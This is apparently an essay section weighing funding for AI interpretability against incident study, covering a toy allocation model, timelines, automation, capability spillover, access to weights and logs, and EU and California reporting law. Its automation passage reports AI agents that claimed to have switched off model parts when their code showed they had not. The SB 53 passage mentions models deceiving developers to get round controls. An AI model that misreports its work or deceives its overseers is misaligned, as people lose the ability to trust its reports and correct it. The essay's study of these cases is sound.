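A small model shows why "less productive" doesn't mean "not worth funding". Suppose a fixed budget goes to interpretability and incident study, and interpretability gets a share $x$. The benefit of each grows with the square root of its funding, so a field needs four times the money to do twice the good. Suppose also that interpretability is half as productive. The total benefit is

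$$B = \sqrt{x} + 2\sqrt{1-x}$$

At the best split, moving a dollar from one field to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-x}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-x = 4x \quad\text{and}\quad x = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

Interpretability gets a fifth of the money because the first dollars in any field do the most good. The benefit at that split is 2.24. Giving interpretability nothing would lower it to 2.00, a loss of about 11%, while an even split would lower it by only about 5%. If the model is roughly right, funders needn't worry much about the exact share.

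The best way to divide the whole budget can be very different from the best use of the next grant. Imagine that interpretability already has $80 million and incident study has $20 million, and that another dollar would do four times as much good in incident study. Someone who believes interpretability should get a fifth of the total would then give all new money to incident study until it reached $320 million, which could take years.

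Potts reasons similarly about people who would rather gather evidence messily than stop to look for theory. He says that if he held this view, he would hope somebody else was willing to take the other side.

The result changes if each field affects how useful the other is. One way to include this is to add a term that is zero unless both have funding:

$$B = \sqrt{x} + 2\sqrt{1-x} + c\sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

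The value of $c$ is positive if progress in either kind of research makes the other more useful, and negative if it leaves the other with less to do.

| Value of $c$ | Best share for interpretability |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 7% |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 39% |

Interpretability's share never exceeds half, however large $c$ gets, because it is still the less productive field. But a moderately negative $c$ reduces its share to zero.

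Nobody has measured $c$, and it could be positive or negative. Records of real failures would let researchers check whether interpretability tools give reliable warnings, which suggests a positive value. But OpenAI removed ChatGPT's flattery by restoring the earlier version, without needing to explain the behavior. That left less for an explanation to add, which suggests a negative value.

The square root is also a guess. If benefits grow with funding to the power $p$ instead, and the fields don't affect each other, the best split is

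$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

If returns diminish slowly ($p = 0.8$), interpretability's share falls to about 3%. Some research may not have diminishing returns at all. The Alignment Research Center's plan to calculate rare failures offers no assurance about a chatbot until it works on networks like the chatbot's, so funding a third of it might achieve very little. A funder should probably give such work enough money to find out whether it can succeed, or none.

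The factor of one half is invented too. Audits in which teams look for a planted fault could measure part of it, if every team got the same hours and budget and the organisers recorded what teams found with each method. Measuring how much harm an incident database prevents would be much harder. Funders could supply one missing number almost immediately by labelling each grant as interpretability, incident study or both.

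### If there isn't much time

Short timelines reduce the value of research that takes a long time to produce useful results. Suppose there is only an even chance that interpretability matures before people need it. In the simple model, that cuts its productivity from a half to a quarter of incident study's, and its best share from 20% to about 6%. Vaintrob considers several general objections and finds the one about time most convincing. Amodei expects reliable diagnosis only in the 2030s, but wants to speed the work up. Either response can make sense, depending on whether more money would make interpretability mature sooner.

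Short timelines count mainly against attempts at complete understanding, so the discount shouldn't apply to everything called interpretability. A probe that detects cyberattack requests, for example, is useful now. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, sceptics told Nanda that their arguments already mattered for his research, and that the people he supervised should do more work with immediate uses. His team moved in that direction two years later.

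Parts of incident study could also take too long to help. A company can investigate a breach and fix the vulnerability within weeks, but a public reporting system takes years to legislate, build and fill with cases. If the most dangerous systems arrive before then, the database will mostly cover earlier systems.

AI systems that do research could shorten the wait. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, think automated interpretability research is likely to make progress that matters for safety, because software can often check the results. They add that a simple version of this automation may help only with problems whose goal people can specify exactly. In the model above, if interpretability became twice as productive and incident study stayed the same, interpretability's best share would rise from a fifth to a half.

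The difficulty is choosing what the software should check. An AI agent could try thousands of sparse autoencoder designs and keep those that reconstruct activations most closely, but Google DeepMind's team found that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the tool more useful.

Agents also misreport their work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Agents sometimes claimed to have switched off parts of a model to see what changed, but their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

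Studying incidents also benefits from automation. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for security incidents, far more than people could have read. If agents take over much of the routine work in both fields, the scarce resource will be the time of people who can tell whether a result is true. That would favour questions whose answers can be checked quickly and independently, such as whether a fix stops a failure from recurring.

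### Helping the wrong project

Charbel-Raphaël also objects that understanding a model may help people build stronger ones, a risk that more money for interpretability would increase. He thinks interpretability is easier to use for capability than for safety because developers can measure capability more readily. He says that research on induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, has already led to better designs. He also mentions the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction of the next word partway through its computation. Developers have used a very similar method to make models run faster.

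But he notes that the paper on faster models doesn't cite the logit lens, so its idea may not have come from interpretability. These examples show that the two kinds of knowledge overlap, but they don't show how much sooner anyone built a stronger model. A reader of the staffing estimates suggested that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 30 to 40% a year. With so many people looking for improvements, a typical interpretability paper probably adds little to capabilities, though one unusually good insight could still add a lot.

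The Federation of American Scientists counts some of this overlap as a benefit. It hopes that interpretability will let people correct a model's outdated facts without making the model worse at other things, which would make it both more reliable and easier to sell. Studying incidents has the same effect, since a company that fixes its product's failures will attract more customers. The allocation model depends on each field's benefit to safety minus any harm it does by speeding up development, another number that nobody has measured. Researchers can reduce the harm without giving up the work. For example, they can publish a tool that detects deception but withhold a finding that mainly makes training cheaper.

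### Who holds the weights and the logs

Researchers can't buy some of the most useful inputs. Without a company's agreement, white-box researchers have to use models with published weights, such as Qwen and Gemma. But the 2026 breaches that investigators have examined most closely involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Studying incidents requires records of what people asked a model to do and what it did, and the company that runs the model usually holds those too. Open weights don't solve this problem, because no company has a full record of how people use the copies they run themselves. Outsiders can therefore often get a model's weights without a record of its use, or a news report about a model without its weights, but they seldom get weights and logs together.

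Governments and invited reviewers have somewhat better access. The UK AI Security Institute could replay its own incident, though Anthropic analysed the activations. OpenAI let outside researchers read transcripts of the Hugging Face breach, within limits.

These limits affect what a grant can buy. A university that gets money for interpretability can start work on an open-weight model the next day. If it gets the same money to study incidents, it may only be able to read news reports more carefully, unless a company also agrees to share its logs. Companies could offer some access without much burden. They could run an outsider's probe on stored activations and return only the scores, or keep a secure copy of any model involved in a serious incident so that investigators can replay the incident later. One such agreement might help an outside team more than funding for several extra staff.

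### What the law asks companies to hand over

European law gives people a right to some explanations of automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that data protection law entitles such a customer to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or a court, which decides what the customer may see.

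A bank could often meet that standard by rerunning its model with less debt or a longer credit history as input, without examining any activations. The words "actually applied" set a stricter requirement, so Rudin's objection to explanations that come from a separate model could still be relevant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions, including those a person makes with the system's help. Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Articles 73 and 86 are outside the chapter that contains most of those duties, but they apply only to systems classified as high-risk, so they will probably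 have little effect before the new dates. The delay doesn't affect Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | An explanation of some automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | Little effect before December 2027 |
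| AI Act, Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, usually within 15 days | Little effect before December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in some regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Applies since January 2026 |

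For now, the refused loan applicant can rely on data protection law if she lives in the EU and the decision was fully automated. If a loan officer made the decision using an automated recommendation, the applicant may have to wait until the end of 2027 for the right in Article 86.

The reporting laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Waymo's 24 incidents in closed lanes, which hurt nobody, would not meet such a definition, although the aviation industry learned a great deal from similar events. SB 53 makes one exception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody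 has been hurt, but developers have to notice the deception first, and the law doesn't require them to look for it inside the model.

Article 73 also requires the developer, after a serious incident, to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This protects evidence for both incident study and interpretability, but only for high-risk systems.

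Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives independent researchers a general right to the incident reports, let alone to the models. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. An outside researcher may learn from a summary that a model deceived its developer, but not which model.
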